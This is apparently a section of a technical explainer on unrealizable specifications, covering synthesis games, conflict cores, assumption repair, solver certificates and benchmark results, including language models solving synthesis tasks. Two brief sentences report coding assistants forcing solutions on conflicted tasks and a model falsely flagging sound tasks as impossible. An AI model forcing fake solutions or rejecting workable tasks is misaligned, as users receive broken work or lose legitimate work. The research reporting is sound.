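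5. If there are several goals, repeat steps 2 to 4 for each, and keep only the states that every collection contains.
6. If this has removed any candidates, return to step 2 with the smaller set. Otherwise, the remaining candidates are the winning region.

The specification is realizable if the system can start in the winning region whatever the first input is.

Without any assumption about cancel, the resource example has no waiting states. In the first round, the solver keeps only the states in which nothing is pending, because the environment can block the grant of any pending request by turning cancel on. In the second round, the system would have to force the game from one of these states into another, but the environment can prevent this by sending a request and turning cancel on in the same step. No candidates remain, so the specification is unrealizable. The environment's counterstrategy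 uses the same inputs that blocked the system. It sends a request with cancel on and then leaves cancel on.

Now suppose the specification assumes that cancel is off infinitely often. A state with a pending request and cancel on becomes a waiting state. The game remains in a waiting state while cancel stays on, and the system can issue the grant when cancel goes off. The solver can then add the states with a pending request and cancel off, because the next step from them leads to a grant or a waiting state. The solver removes no candidates, so the specification is realizable.

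Waiting states also create a risk that the system could win by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it, which is rarely what the user wants. Maoz and Ringert's tools include a check for specifications that allow this.

### Contracts with numbers

LTL signals are either on or off, but requirements for physical systems often involve speeds, temperatures or counters without a fixed limit. Unbounded numbers can create infinitely many states, and no algorithm can then decide realizability in every case.

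Engineers still need to know whether a specification is realizable. In one approach to designing aircraft and similar systems, each component has a contract of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A proof that the whole system is safe relies on these contracts. If one of them is unrealizable, the proof may be logically correct but useless, because nobody can build that component.

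In 2015 Gacek, Katis, Whalen and colleagues developed two checks for testing such contracts with an SMT solver. Both apply to histories, which are sequences of inputs and outputs that have obeyed the contract so far. The base check tests whether every history of up to n steps from the start can continue for every allowed next input. The extension check tests the same for every n-step history, wherever it begins. If both succeed, a component that obeys the contract at each step can never get stuck, so the contract is realizable. Each check needs only a "for all" followed by a "there is", as in the solver queries for clamp and the equal split.

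A failed base check is weaker evidence, because the check can fail even when a working controller exists. Suppose a tank starts empty, holds at most 10 liters and receives up to 1 liter per step. An open valve drains 1 liter per step, but it responds to commands one step late. A controller that always commands the valve to open will never let the tank overflow. But the contract also permits a history in which the valve stays closed until the tank is full, after which the next liter causes an overflow whatever the controller does. The base check finds this dead end and fails, so a tool that treats the failure as proof of impossibility gives the wrong verdict.

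Katis and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 with an algorithm that resembles the winning-region computation. It starts with all the states the contract allows and removes those from which the environment can force a violation. For the tank, it removes the state in which the tank is full and the valve is closed. The controller can avoid the removed state from every other state, so the contract is realizable. But with unbounded numbers, the algorithm may keep removing states forever.

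NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) makes these checks available to engineers who don't write temporal logic. The user writes requirements such as "upon request the arbiter shall within 3 ticks satisfy grant" in a restricted form of English, and FRET translates them into logic. It then uses an outside solver to check whether a component could satisfy them all. FRET can also divide the requirements into groups that share no outputs and check each group separately. If any group is unrealizable, so is the whole set.

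In the FRET example, the environment only has to keep cancel on until the 3-tick deadline passes to defeat the system, so a finite history shows the violation. Without the deadline, the environment would have to keep cancel on forever.

### Infinitely many states

Newer methods handle full LTL over unbounded data by reducing it to the on/off case. *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (2025) replaces the numbers in the problem with a finite set of true-or-false facts about them and gives the result to an ordinary LTL synthesizer. If the synthesizer returns a counterstrategy, the method has to check whether it is spurious, meaning that it relies on behavior that is impossible with the actual numbers.

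For example, suppose a system can subtract 1 from a natural number x at each step and has to reach x = 0. If the simplified problem tracks only whether x is greater than 0, the environment can keep x positive after every subtraction. This counterstrategy is spurious, because a natural number cannot keep decreasing forever. The remedy is to add the fact that repeated subtraction eventually brings x to 0, and then try again. The 2025 method can encode such long-run facts as well as facts about single steps. Since the underlying problem is undecidable, the cycle of simplifying and refining may never end.

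Methods like this need a synthesizer that returns counterstrategies as well as solutions. Křetínský and colleagues added this feature to the 2026 version of SemML, and several tools for infinite-state problems already use it.

### What the competitions show

SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for reactive synthesis tools, has run since 2014. Its LTL track counts the specifications each tool solves, whether realizable or not. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the rules allow no wrong answers. In the synthesis part, a tool has to output a circuit for each realizable specification. The organizers check the circuit with a model checker, a program that exhaustively tests whether a finite system satisfies a formula. For an unrealizable specification, the tool only has to report the verdict. Křetínský and colleagues say that many tools therefore focus on producing solutions for realizable specifications.

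Despite the doubly exponential worst case, many of the benchmarks are easy. Křetínský and colleagues ran four tools on the 1,585 specifications in their copy of the 2025 benchmark set. All four solved 924 of them in under 10 seconds each, and none solved another 128 within 30 minutes. SemML 2.0 decided realizability for 1,412, the most of the four. These totals combine realizable and unrealizable specifications, so they do not show whether it is harder to prove that a system exists or that none does.

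Jacobs and colleagues describe a family of tools that search in parallel for a winning strategy for the system and one for the environment, gradually relaxing a limit on the search. Because one player always has a finite winning strategy, one of the searches must succeed given enough time and memory.

Language models now solve more of these problems than the specialized tools. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) gave two models the 1,586 specifications from the 2025 competition, after removing names and comments that might reveal the answer. They asked for a circuit if the specification was realizable and otherwise for a counterstrategy, also written as a circuit. A model checker tested every answer. If it found an error, the language model received an example of the failure and could try again.

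| Method | First answer | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt (2025 winner) | 1,297 | | |
| SemML (2025 runner-up) | 1,295 | | |

The comparison understates the models' results in one respect. A competition tool could solve an unrealizable specification by reporting only that it was unrealizable, but a model had to supply a counterstrategy that passed the check. Of GPT-5.5's 1,392 correct first answers, 752 were counterstrategies and 640 were systems. The competition's data list only 419 specifications as unrealizable and 458 as realizable, with no status for the rest. GPT-5.5 therefore produced checked proofs of unrealizability for at least 333 specifications that the data did not list as unrealizable.

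These results differ from those on conflicted tasks, where coding assistants often forced a solution. Schmitt and colleagues' prompt allowed the model to answer "impossible", but the model had to support that answer with a counterstrategy, and an incorrect counterstrategy failed the check just as an incorrect system did. The models also had a precise specification, which an assistant working from a bug report usually lacks.

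GPT-5.5 solved 123 specifications on the first attempt without any intermediate reasoning, 911 at the lowest reasoning setting and 1,392 at the highest. Some of the answers that did not count may also have been correct, because the model checker timed out after 10 minutes on a significant share of them.

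## How can a tool show which requirements clash?

A counterstrategy proves that a specification is impossible, but it does not isolate the requirements responsible, which may be only a few among dozens. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the requirements that conflicts even without the others. The core is minimal if removing any one of its requirements removes the conflict.

Suppose the specification for a web application has four requirements:

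- (A) Sessions end after 15 idle minutes.
- (B) An export must be able to run for 60 minutes without user input.
- (C) Exports run only inside a live session.
- (D) Passwords have 12 characters.

Any two of A, B and C are compatible. A and B can both hold if an export may continue after its session ends, A and C if exports are short, and B and C if sessions last longer. All three cannot hold together, because the session ends 45 minutes too early. D is irrelevant to the conflict, so the minimal core is A, B and C.

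To give this to an SMT solver, let s be the number of idle minutes before a session ends, e the number of minutes an export can run without input, and p the length of a password. The requirements become s = 15, e ≥ 60, e ≤ s and p = 12. The first three imply 60 ≤ 15, which is false.

### Deleting requirements one at a time

The simplest way to find a minimal core is to try leaving out each requirement in turn. If the rest still conflict, the algorithm deletes that requirement for good. Otherwise it puts the requirement back.

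| Solver call | Requirements tested | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | unsat | There is a conflict |
| 2 | B, C, D | sat | Keep A |
| 3 | A, C, D | sat | Keep B |
| 4 | A, B, D | sat | Keep C |
| 5 | A, B, C | unsat | Delete D |

Four requirements take five calls, and n requirements take n + 1. One pass is enough because conflict is monotonic, meaning that adding requirements to a conflicting set never removes the conflict. Call 2 shows that B, C and D are compatible. Any subset of them is then compatible too, so no later deletion can make A unnecessary. Many SMT solvers can return a core along with the answer "unsat". That core may not be minimal, but the deletion algorithm can start from it instead of the whole specification.

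A specification can have several minimal cores. Suppose a security policy adds requirement E, that no session stays open after 30 idle minutes, or s ≤ 30. E is compatible with A, but B, C and E conflict even without A. The order of the tests determines which core the algorithm finds. If it tests A first, the other requirements still conflict, so it deletes A and ends with B, C and E. If it tests E first, it ends with A, B and C.

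A developer who saw only the core A, B and C might raise the 15-minute limit to 60, and the specification would still be impossible to satisfy because of E. Changing B or C can resolve both conflicts, since both cores contain them. But the developer can't tell from the cores which change is preferable, and different changes lead to different products. For example, the client could accept shorter exports or let exports continue in the background after the session ends.

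### Explanations in package managers

Programmers already see explanations like this when they install software libraries. *Dependency Resolution*, a guide in the documentation for pip, Python's standard package installer, gives the example of a user who requests package_coffee 0.44.1 and package_tea 4.3.0. The coffee package needs package_water 2.4.2 or later but below 3.0.0, while the tea package needs exactly 2.3.1. pip stops with a ResolutionImpossible error that lists the two packages and their incompatible demands. The guide suggests requesting a wider range of versions. If the search exceeds its depth limit, pip instead reports ResolutionTooDeep, which doesn't establish whether the requirements clash.

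When a conflict runs through a chain of packages, listing them may not explain it. Natalie Weizenbaum introduced the PubGrub algorithm in 2018 for the package manager of the programming language Dart. PubGrub records the cause of every dead end it reaches and, if no solution exists, can turn those records into a step-by-step proof. In an example from Dart's documentation, a project needs foo 1 and baz 1. Foo 1 depends on bar 2, which depends on baz 3, so foo 1 requires baz 3 and the project needs two incompatible versions of baz. Without the intermediate step, the conflict would be hard to understand because the user never asked for bar.

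### Cores for systems that run forever

For a reactive specification, a tool usually reduces the set of system guarantees and keeps the assumptions about the environment fixed. An unrealizable core is a subset of the guarantees that no system can satisfy under those assumptions. Adding a guarantee restricts only the system, so it cannot make an unrealizable specification realizable. Because of this monotonicity, the deletion algorithm still works, but each test now requires solving a game.

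Kress-Gazit and Torfah's arbiter may grant nothing while the permission signal is off. When it serves two processes, its specification has two minimal cores, each consisting of the permission rule and the guarantee to answer one process's requests. Weakening only the guarantee for process 1 leaves the permission rule in conflict with the guarantee for process 2.

In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2021) use a lift with three floors as a larger example. Among other requirements, the lift must start on floor 1, must not move up when nobody has pressed a button, and must visit every floor infinitely often. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave floor 1. One core therefore consists of the starting position, the rule against moving up, and the requirement to visit floor 2 infinitely often.

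The specification has five more cores, and some are less obvious. One of them leaves out the starting position and contains the rule against moving up, the visits to floor 3, the duty to answer requests from floor 1, and a limit of one floor per move. The environment presses the button on floor 1, which forces the lift to go there. The lift may use that request to climb to floor 2, but by then the request is off, and without another one it can never reach floor 3. All six cores contain the rule against moving up, so it is the only guarantee an engineer could weaken on its own to make the specification realizable.

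### QuickCore: finding one core faster

Maoz and Shalom's algorithm QuickCore finds one core of a GR(1) specification. The "infinitely often" guarantees make the game slow to solve, so the algorithm tries to remove those first:

1. Solve the game without any "infinitely often" guarantees. If the specification is still unrealizable, discard all of them, together with the "infinitely often" assumptions. The environment can then win in finitely many steps, so promises about the long run make no difference.
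2. If the game in step 1 is realizable, at least one of these guarantees belongs in the core. Reduce them to a minimal set while keeping all the other guarantees.
3. Reduce the guarantees about single steps in the same way.
4. Compute the system's winning region once. Then try deleting each guarantee about the start, and check whether the system could begin in that region. This does not require solving the game again.

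In the lift example, step 2 leaves the visits to floor 2, step 3 leaves the rule against moving up, and step 4 keeps the starting position.

In steps 2 and 3, QuickCore uses delta debugging, an older method that tests groups of requirements before single ones. If half of the guarantees are unrealizable on their own, one test is enough to discard the other half. With n guarantees, delta debugging may need on the order of n² tests in the worst case, compared with n + 1 for deleting guarantees one by one. But Maoz and Shalom cite earlier experiments in which delta debugging was almost always much faster.

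A comparison of QuickCore with delta debugging alone used 40 unrealizable specifications that students had written for Lego robots and 30 artificially enlarged hardware specifications. QuickCore's advantage was larger on specifications that took delta debugging longer. Among the newer robot specifications, it was about 17 times as fast on those that took delta debugging 10 to 100 seconds, and about 67 times as fast on those that took longer. On the hardware specifications in the same two ranges, it was about three and five times as fast. QuickCore was often slower when delta debugging needed less than a tenth of a second, but the difference hardly matters there. The median reduction in the number of games solved was only 11% to 20%, so most of the gain probably comes from solving easier games.

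On the robot specifications, the cores contained about five guarantees on average, typically less than a fifth of the total. They were close in size to the smallest cores the researchers found.

### Punch: finding all the cores

Punch, from the same paper, finds every minimal core. It first finds one core, then tests whether the full specification is still unrealizable without each member in turn. If removing a member makes the specification realizable, that member belongs to every core. Otherwise, there must be another core without that member, and Punch searches for it in the reduced specification. The search is complete because a minimal core cannot contain another one, so every other minimal core lacks at least one member of the first.

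For the web application with requirement E, suppose Punch first finds the core A, B and C. Removing either B or C makes the remaining requirements compatible, so B and C belong to every core. Removing A leaves a conflict, so Punch searches B, C, D and E and finds the only other core. After checking only the first core, a tool could report that changing B or C might be enough, but changing A alone would not be.

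Of the 40 robot specifications, 28 had more than one core, 14 had at least five, and four had at least 100. Punch found all the cores of 36 specifications within ten minutes. A simple exhaustive search managed this for fewer than half of them. The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, so no algorithm can list them all quickly in every case. A complete list may also be of little use if it has 100 entries. Maoz and Shalom leave open how many cores a tool should show and in what order.

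A core also has to refer to what the user wrote. Specification languages offer convenient constructs that a tool translates into simpler formulas before solving the game. In one of Maoz and Shalom's examples, a signal b must be on at the start and must always equal a. A construct called a monitor defines a as initially off. If the tool looks for the core only among the ordinary guarantees, it reports the two about b and omits the definition of a, although the conflict disappears without that definition. Their implementation labels each formula with the line it came from and treats the monitor's lines as possible members of the core.

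### Repairing a specification with a new assumption

Once users know which requirements conflict, they can repair a reactive specification in two general ways. They can weaken a guarantee, for example by requiring a grant only once the environment permits it, or they can add an assumption that rules out the environment's winning behavior. An engineer may have left out such an assumption because it seemed too obvious to write down.

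Alur and colleagues generate candidate assumptions from a counterstrategy. Their method looks for statements of a few simple forms that are true whenever the environment follows the counterstrategy, such as "eventually cancel stays on forever". The negation of any such statement is a candidate, because an environment that obeys it can no longer follow the counterstrategy. If the specification is still unrealizable with the new assumption, the method computes a new counterstrategy and repeats, up to a depth the user sets.

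In the request-and-cancel example, where cancel forbids any grant, the environment wins by sending a request and keeping cancel on forever. Several statements are true of this counterstrategy, and their negations are different repairs:

| True of the counterstrategy | Assumption that blocks it |
|---|---|
| Eventually cancel stays on forever | Cancel is off infinitely often |
| At some step, a request arrives while cancel is on | No request arrives while cancel is on |
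| At some step, cancel is on | Cancel is never on |

Each of these assumptions makes the specification realizable if the system sees each input before it responds. With either of the last two, the system can grant every request immediately instead of waiting for cancel to turn off.

Assuming only that cancel is off infinitely often repairs the specification if the system sees cancel before choosing its output, but not if it has to choose first. In that case, the environment can turn cancel on whenever the system issues a grant and leave it off otherwise. The system must then either break the rule about cancel by issuing a grant or leave the request unanswered.

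A method that works from a counterstrategy may have a lot to process. Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert report in *A symbolic justice violations transition system for unrealizable GR(1) specifications* that counterstrategies often contain thousands of states, and they developed a more compact representation. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) use that representation in one repair algorithm and derive assumptions directly from the specification in another.

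### Repairs based on interpolation

Alur and colleagues ask the user to choose which variables the new assumptions may mention. A user who doesn't yet understand the conflict may choose badly. Cavezza and Alrajeh (2017), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, avoid this step by using interpolants. If two formulas contradict each other, an interpolant is a third formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that appear in both.

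Here the first formula describes one play of the game in which the environment follows its counterstrategy, and the second describes the guarantees in an unrealizable core. The interpolant is therefore a reason why this play breaks those guarantees, without irrelevant details. The method translates the interpolant into temporal logic and negates it to obtain candidate assumptions.

They tested this on a lift much like the one above, which cannot move unless someone presses a button. The interpolant was that no button was on in the first two steps of the play. This led to three alternative assumptions, each of which made the specification realizable:

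- Some button is on at the start.
- Whenever no button is on, some button is on at the next step.
- Some button is on infinitely often.

They also took realizable specifications of a communication bus for computer chips and removed the assumption that a "ready" signal is on infinitely often. The method always found assumptions related to the missing one, but it produced many alternative repairs, 17 for the version with two devices competing for the bus and 80 for the version with eight. In the smallest version, one repair required the signal to be on at least every second step, which is stricter than the removed assumption.

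### Repairs that make the task trivial

The main danger is that a new assumption may make the specification easy to satisfy by excluding the cases it was written for. If the assumptions contradict each other, every system satisfies the specification, just as every program satisfies a specification whose precondition is never true. The first repair for the lift creates such a contradiction, because the specification already assumed that no button is on at the start.

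Alur and colleagues discard any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions. This check doesn't catch assumptions that are consistent but too strong. "Cancel is never on" is consistent, but it excludes every case where cancel is used. For the web application, the equivalent assumption would be that no user is ever idle for 15 minutes. Sessions would then stay open during exports, but the client asked for exports that run without user input.

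The same problem arose in their example with the "clear" signal, which can block every valid grant. Two of the repairs they list require clear to be off at all times, which they note may not be what the designer intended. A less restrictive repair requires the request signal to be off infinitely often, and clear to be off whenever request is off and at the next step.

To limit this problem, they prefer weaker assumptions, which exclude less of the environment's behavior. Their method produces the weakest candidate for each form of assumption and choice of variables. If the user selects only cancel in the request-and-cancel example, the method cannot propose that requests and cancel never coincide, and may instead propose the stronger assumption that cancel is never on. Cavezza and Alrajeh's method obtains weaker assumptions from the same variables because it needs to exclude only one play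 of the counterstrategy.

Another safeguard is to remove unnecessary assumptions. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* applies the idea of a core to assumptions by finding a minimal subset that still makes the specification realizable. A controller built from this subset works in more environments. But this method would keep "cancel is never on" if it were the only assumption, because the specification is unrealizable without it. Someone who knows the real environment still has to decide whether an assumption is true, because a solver can check only what follows from it.

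### Do people understand the explanations?

There is much less evidence about whether these explanations help people than about how fast tools can compute them. Maoz and Shalom say they did not test whether engineers find cores useful.

Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students who used Spectra for a semester and wrote 88 specifications, in 599 versions. Unrealizability was among the main obstacles, and students mentioned in their messages that they had difficulty interpreting a counterstrategy. The researchers left out the compact representation of counterstrategies and the automatic repairs, partly on the advice of their developers, because these tools did not seem mature enough. The study therefore doesn't show whether either would have helped.

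A tool can also let the user explore the conflict by playing the game. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an approach in which the user tries to carry out a robot's specification while the tool controls the environment. The user sees only one line of play instead of a large table of moves. In the request-and-cancel example, the user would keep waiting for cancel to turn off. No finite session can show that it never will, so the user would have to work that out from the repetition or an additional explanation. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues instead give non-experts feedback in ordinary language when a robot cannot do what they ask.

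The most direct evidence comes from the engineering company Bosch. For *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers. The engineers found it difficult to identify inconsistent specifications and to understand formal notation. In a separate experiment, 13 engineers who knew formal methods compared a model checker's raw output with an explanation of the same kind of error. The explanation named the components and requirements involved and highlighted the relevant variables and states. Most participants thought it helped them understand the error better and faster.

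This is encouraging, but the group was small and the comparison relied on the engineers' opinions. There was no control group, so practice may account for part of the difference. The errors were also cases in which the requirements for a system's parts did not together guarantee the requirement for the whole, which is a different problem from an unrealizable specification.

Even a correct and short explanation can fail because of its wording. In June 2020, researchers tested a draft of pip's conflict message on Python users ranging from a recent graduate to people with 20 years of experience. According to pip's *error messages 8377 findings recommendations*, most participants did not understand the symbol "~=", which means "a compatible version". One guessed that it meant "not equal". The notes are preliminary and their numbers are inconsistent. They report that 15 of 17 participants misunderstood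 the symbol, but also that only ten of the 17 planned sessions took place. The researchers recommended explaining such symbols in plain language and adding a few concrete suggestions, which three participants had asked for.

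## What makes an "impossible" verdict checkable?

An explanation of a conflict is useful only if the conflict is real. When an SMT solver returns "sat" for a formula such as lo ≤ r ≤ hi, it can also return values for the unknowns, and anyone can check the answer by putting them into the formula. A bare "unsat" comes with nothing to check, so the user has to trust the solver. A certificate is an artifact that lets someone check a verdict without trusting the tool that produced it.

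### Solvers make mistakes

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports wrong verdicts from five solvers. One test asked for a set B of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but Z3 returned "unsat" with its default settings. A coding tool that relied on this answer would have wrongly rejected the task.

In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) looked for bugs in Z3 and cvc5 by running both on automatically generated formulas and comparing the results. Developers confirmed 43 bugs and fixed 40 of them. Not all of the bugs concerned "unsat" answers; in one case, cvc5 rejected a valid set of values.

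Wrong verdicts seem to be rare in ordinary use. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), Z3 and cvc5 agreed on all 30,934 queries for which they gave a definite answer. Agreement is good evidence but not proof, because two solvers can make the same mistake. Philipp found that Boolector and Bitwuzla both misinterpreted the same construct and returned "unsat" for a satisfiable formula.

A language model's opinion requires more trust still, as GPT-5.6 Sol's false alarms on sound tasks showed.

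### Proof-carrying code

The usual remedy is to let an untrusted program search for a proof and a small trusted program check it. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), used this division of labor to let an operating system run code from an untrusted source. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the method in more detail:

1. The code's recipient publishes a safety policy, which defines formally what the code may do.
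2. The producer supplies the code with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient computes a formula from the code and the policy. If the formula has a proof, the code is safe.
4. The recipient checks that the supplied proof really proves this formula, and only then runs the code.

The check works even if the producer is careless or malicious. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature offers less protection because it shows only who produced the code, and trusted people make mistakes.

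The recipient still has to trust the policy and the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* uses the term "trusted computing base" for everything the user must trust, and presents a checker small enough for a person to examine in machine language.

Recent research systems apply the idea to Linux. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. If the first block has u bytes, the second has at most 800 − u, so they always fit. But the Linux kernel's analysis tracks each length separately, as a value between 0 and 800, and rejects the program because the two might add up to 1,600. Outside the kernel, the solver cvc5 can prove that an overflow is impossible. The kernel then only has to check the proof, which has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

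A small checker can also have bugs. Cai and colleagues found 13 in an existing kernel checker of about 5,000 lines. The checker accepted some proof steps without checking them, and a forged certificate could make the kernel accept an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable, and it is 1.3 times as fast.

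Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker, misread the number −010 as octal, which made it −8. Given the requirements "x₈ is true" and "x₁₀ is false", with the second written as −010, it reported a contradiction where there was none.

### A certificate for each kind of impossibility

The form of the certificate depends on why the task is impossible:

| Impossible because | Certificate | What checks it | Main cost |
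|---|---|---|---|
| One input has no acceptable output | The witness input and a proof that every output fails | A person or an SMT proof checker | Usually small |
| True-or-false requirements clash | A clausal proof, for example in the LRAT format | A SAT proof checker | Size of the proof |
| Requirements about numbers or other data clash | An SMT proof, for example in the Alethe format | An SMT proof checker or a proof assistant | Steps the checker does not support |
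| The grammar is too small | A derivation in unrealizability logic | A check of each rule, plus a solver for the formulas | Finding the hypotheses |
| The environment can defeat every system | A counterstrategy | A model checker | Time for large specifications |
| Any of these, stated in Lean | A theorem | The Lean kernel | Slow computation inside the kernel |

A witness input is often almost a complete certificate. For clamp, the input (4, 5, 3) leaves the requirement 5 ≤ r ≤ 3, which a person can see is impossible. In harder cases, the input alone isn't enough, because the solver found it by returning "sat" for a formula that includes "for all outputs", and nobody can test every output. The remedy is to substitute the witness into the specification and have the solver search for an acceptable output. The solver should then return "unsat", with a proof.

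### Refuting four clauses in full

A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables can only be true or false. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its parts to be true. Suppose that p means "the login page offers a password" and k means "it offers a security key". With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the requirements are:

1. p ∨ k (the page offers at least one of them)
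2. p ∨ ¬k (a key needs a password as a fallback)
3. ¬p ∨ k (a password needs a key as a second factor)
4. ¬p ∨ ¬k (the page never offers both)

A resolution proof repeatedly takes two clauses that disagree about one variable, removes that variable and joins what is left:

5. p (from 1 and 2)
6. ¬p (from 3 and 4)
7. the empty clause (from 5 and 6)

The four requirements conflict because they lead to the empty clause, which has no part that could be true. A reader can check each new line against two earlier ones without knowing how the solver found it.

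Philipp uses the same four clauses to explain the LRAT format, which needs only two steps here. The first adds the clause p as number 5, with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that p is false. Clause 1 then forces k to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so p must be true. The second step adds the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 forces p to be true, clause 3 forces k to be true, and clause 4 is then false.

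An LRAT proof includes hints that show the checker why each new clause is justified. The older DRAT format has no hints, so the checker has to work this out itself. Both formats let a solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add clauses that don't follow from the others, provided the additions cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof can now take less time than solving the problem.

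*Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) explains that a checked proof shows that a particular formula is unsatisfiable even if the solver has flaws. However, proofs for hard problems can be enormous. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) reports that the fastest verified checker in his comparison took 0.76 seconds to check a 276 MB proof certificate, while another verified checker took 43 minutes for one of 58.7 GB. Szeider also re-solved a geometry problem about empty hexagons among 30 points, which produced 174 TB of certificates. His tool checked them while the solver was still running and stored none. He estimates that checking took about 21% as much processor time as solving.

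Producing proofs can also slow the solver. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered a version of its solver Mallob with real-time proof checking in that year's SAT Competition. This version performed significantly worse than the ordinary one, but it also used a different underlying solver, so proof checking may not explain the whole gap.

### How much of SMT solving can a checker verify?

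An SMT proof has to justify arithmetic as well as logic. For the web application discussed earlier, with s for the idle limit and e for the export time, the relevant parts of the clashing requirements are:

- e − 60 ≥ 0
- s − e ≥ 0
- 15 − s ≥ 0

Adding the three lines gives −45 ≥ 0, which is false. A proof of this kind lists a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all three, and the checker only has to multiply and add. Other steps justify simplifying the formula or substituting particular values for the variable in a "for all" statement.

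SMT proofs have no standard format. *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* (Lachnitt, Fleury et al., 2025) describes two of the main formats. Alethe has 103 rules and its own checker, Carcara. The Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC) follows cvc5's internal reasoning and has more than 600 rules. A proof may contain holes, which are steps without enough detail for a checker to verify them efficiently.

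In *Lean-SMT*, Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) measured how many proofs could pass a check. They used 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from a solver competition and allowed 20 minutes to solve and check each one.

| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Proofs accepted | Accepted without holes | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 | 73% |
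| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 | 57% |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 | 17% |

The last column counts only proofs without holes. Ethos accepted the most proofs, but it requires more trust, because it is an ordinary C++ program with its own description of cvc5's rules. Lean-SMT rebuilds each proof for Lean's small kernel, but it supports only about 200 of the rules. The test problems came from areas that Lean-SMT was meant to cover. These areas did not include bit-vectors or strings, which are common in software, so the share for SMT as a whole could be lower.

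Lachnitt and colleagues had better results with problems from the proof assistant Isabelle. In their largest set, Isabelle accepted 2,906 of cvc5's 2,924 proofs. On the problems that veriT had also solved, cvc5's proofs averaged 270 lines and took Isabelle about 1.3 seconds each to check.

By late 2026, Philipp's project had certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 packages of Rust code. Philipp had AI agents extend the Z3 solver to write certificates and build checkers for them, and proof tools then verified the checkers. Certifying the answers and checking how the verifier had translated the code took 1,345 seconds in total, about as long as the original verification. Philipp points out that the agents designed the certificate format for this code, so the result does not predict coverage elsewhere. For example, queries about strings are still reported as "not certified".

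### Certificates for grammars and games

Most tools that prove a grammar too small, including NOPE and NAY, leave no certificate, as Nagy and colleagues point out. A derivation in unrealizability logic fills this gap. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the task is to set y to 10 with the grammar

Start ::= y := E

E ::= x | E + 1

On the input x = 15, the derivation uses the hypothesis that E is always at least 15. A checker has to confirm that x satisfies this hypothesis, that adding 1 preserves it, and that a number that is at least 15 cannot be 10. These three checks cover infinitely many programs. If an SMT solver performs them, the user has to trust the solver unless it supplies its own proofs.

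The certificate for a reactive specification is a counterstrategy. In the prediction task, the counterstrategy is the environment's one-bit machine. To check it, a model checker connects the machine to a system that may choose any output at each step and looks for an infinite run that satisfies the specification. If no such run exists, no system can satisfy the specification against this environment.

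The check can be slow when the machine or the formula is large. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) reports that model checkers could not verify some of the systems submitted in 2014 and a larger number in 2015. It suggests that synthesis tools could supply part of the argument, such as a measure of progress toward each "eventually" goal.

### Turning a verdict into a theorem

A checker normally returns only "accepted" or "rejected". Szeider's tool turns a SAT certificate into a Lean theorem stating that a specific formula has no solution, and other proofs can use that theorem. If the original problem is also translated into clauses in Lean, the user can prove the translation correct, and a faulty translation makes the proof fail. Szeider did this for the theorem that any two-coloring of the connections among 18 points includes four points whose connections all have the same color.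 The certificates totaled 85.5 GB. Solving took 6.5 hours of processor time, and checking took 3.3 hours.

Lean's kernel is slow at long computations. In *count-catcher* (2026), it took 24 seconds to check a small certificate that compiled code checked in 16 milliseconds, and it needed more than 64 GB of memory for a larger one. Szeider's tool therefore runs the check as compiled code and records the result as an extra axiom. This makes Lean's compiler part of the trusted base, but Lean lists the axiom with the theorem, so readers can see the dependence. On the 276 MB certificate, the tool used about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker.

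### A valid proof of the wrong problem

A certificate can be valid and still not support the verdict. Users of SMT solvers often add a requirement temporarily and then withdraw it. Philipp found that one solver, Sundance, ignored the command to withdraw. When a conflict existed only because of the withdrawn requirement, Sundance returned "unsat" with a proof, and a verified checker accepted it. The proof was correct, but the formula it refuted still included the requirement the user had withdrawn.

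A checker has to compare the proof's assumptions with the user's current requirements. Philipp's SMT checkers return "certified" only if every assumption the proof depends on is one of those requirements. If the proof depends on anything else, they return "certified-relative" and list the assumptions that the proof refutes. This comparison can't show whether the formula correctly translates what the user meant.

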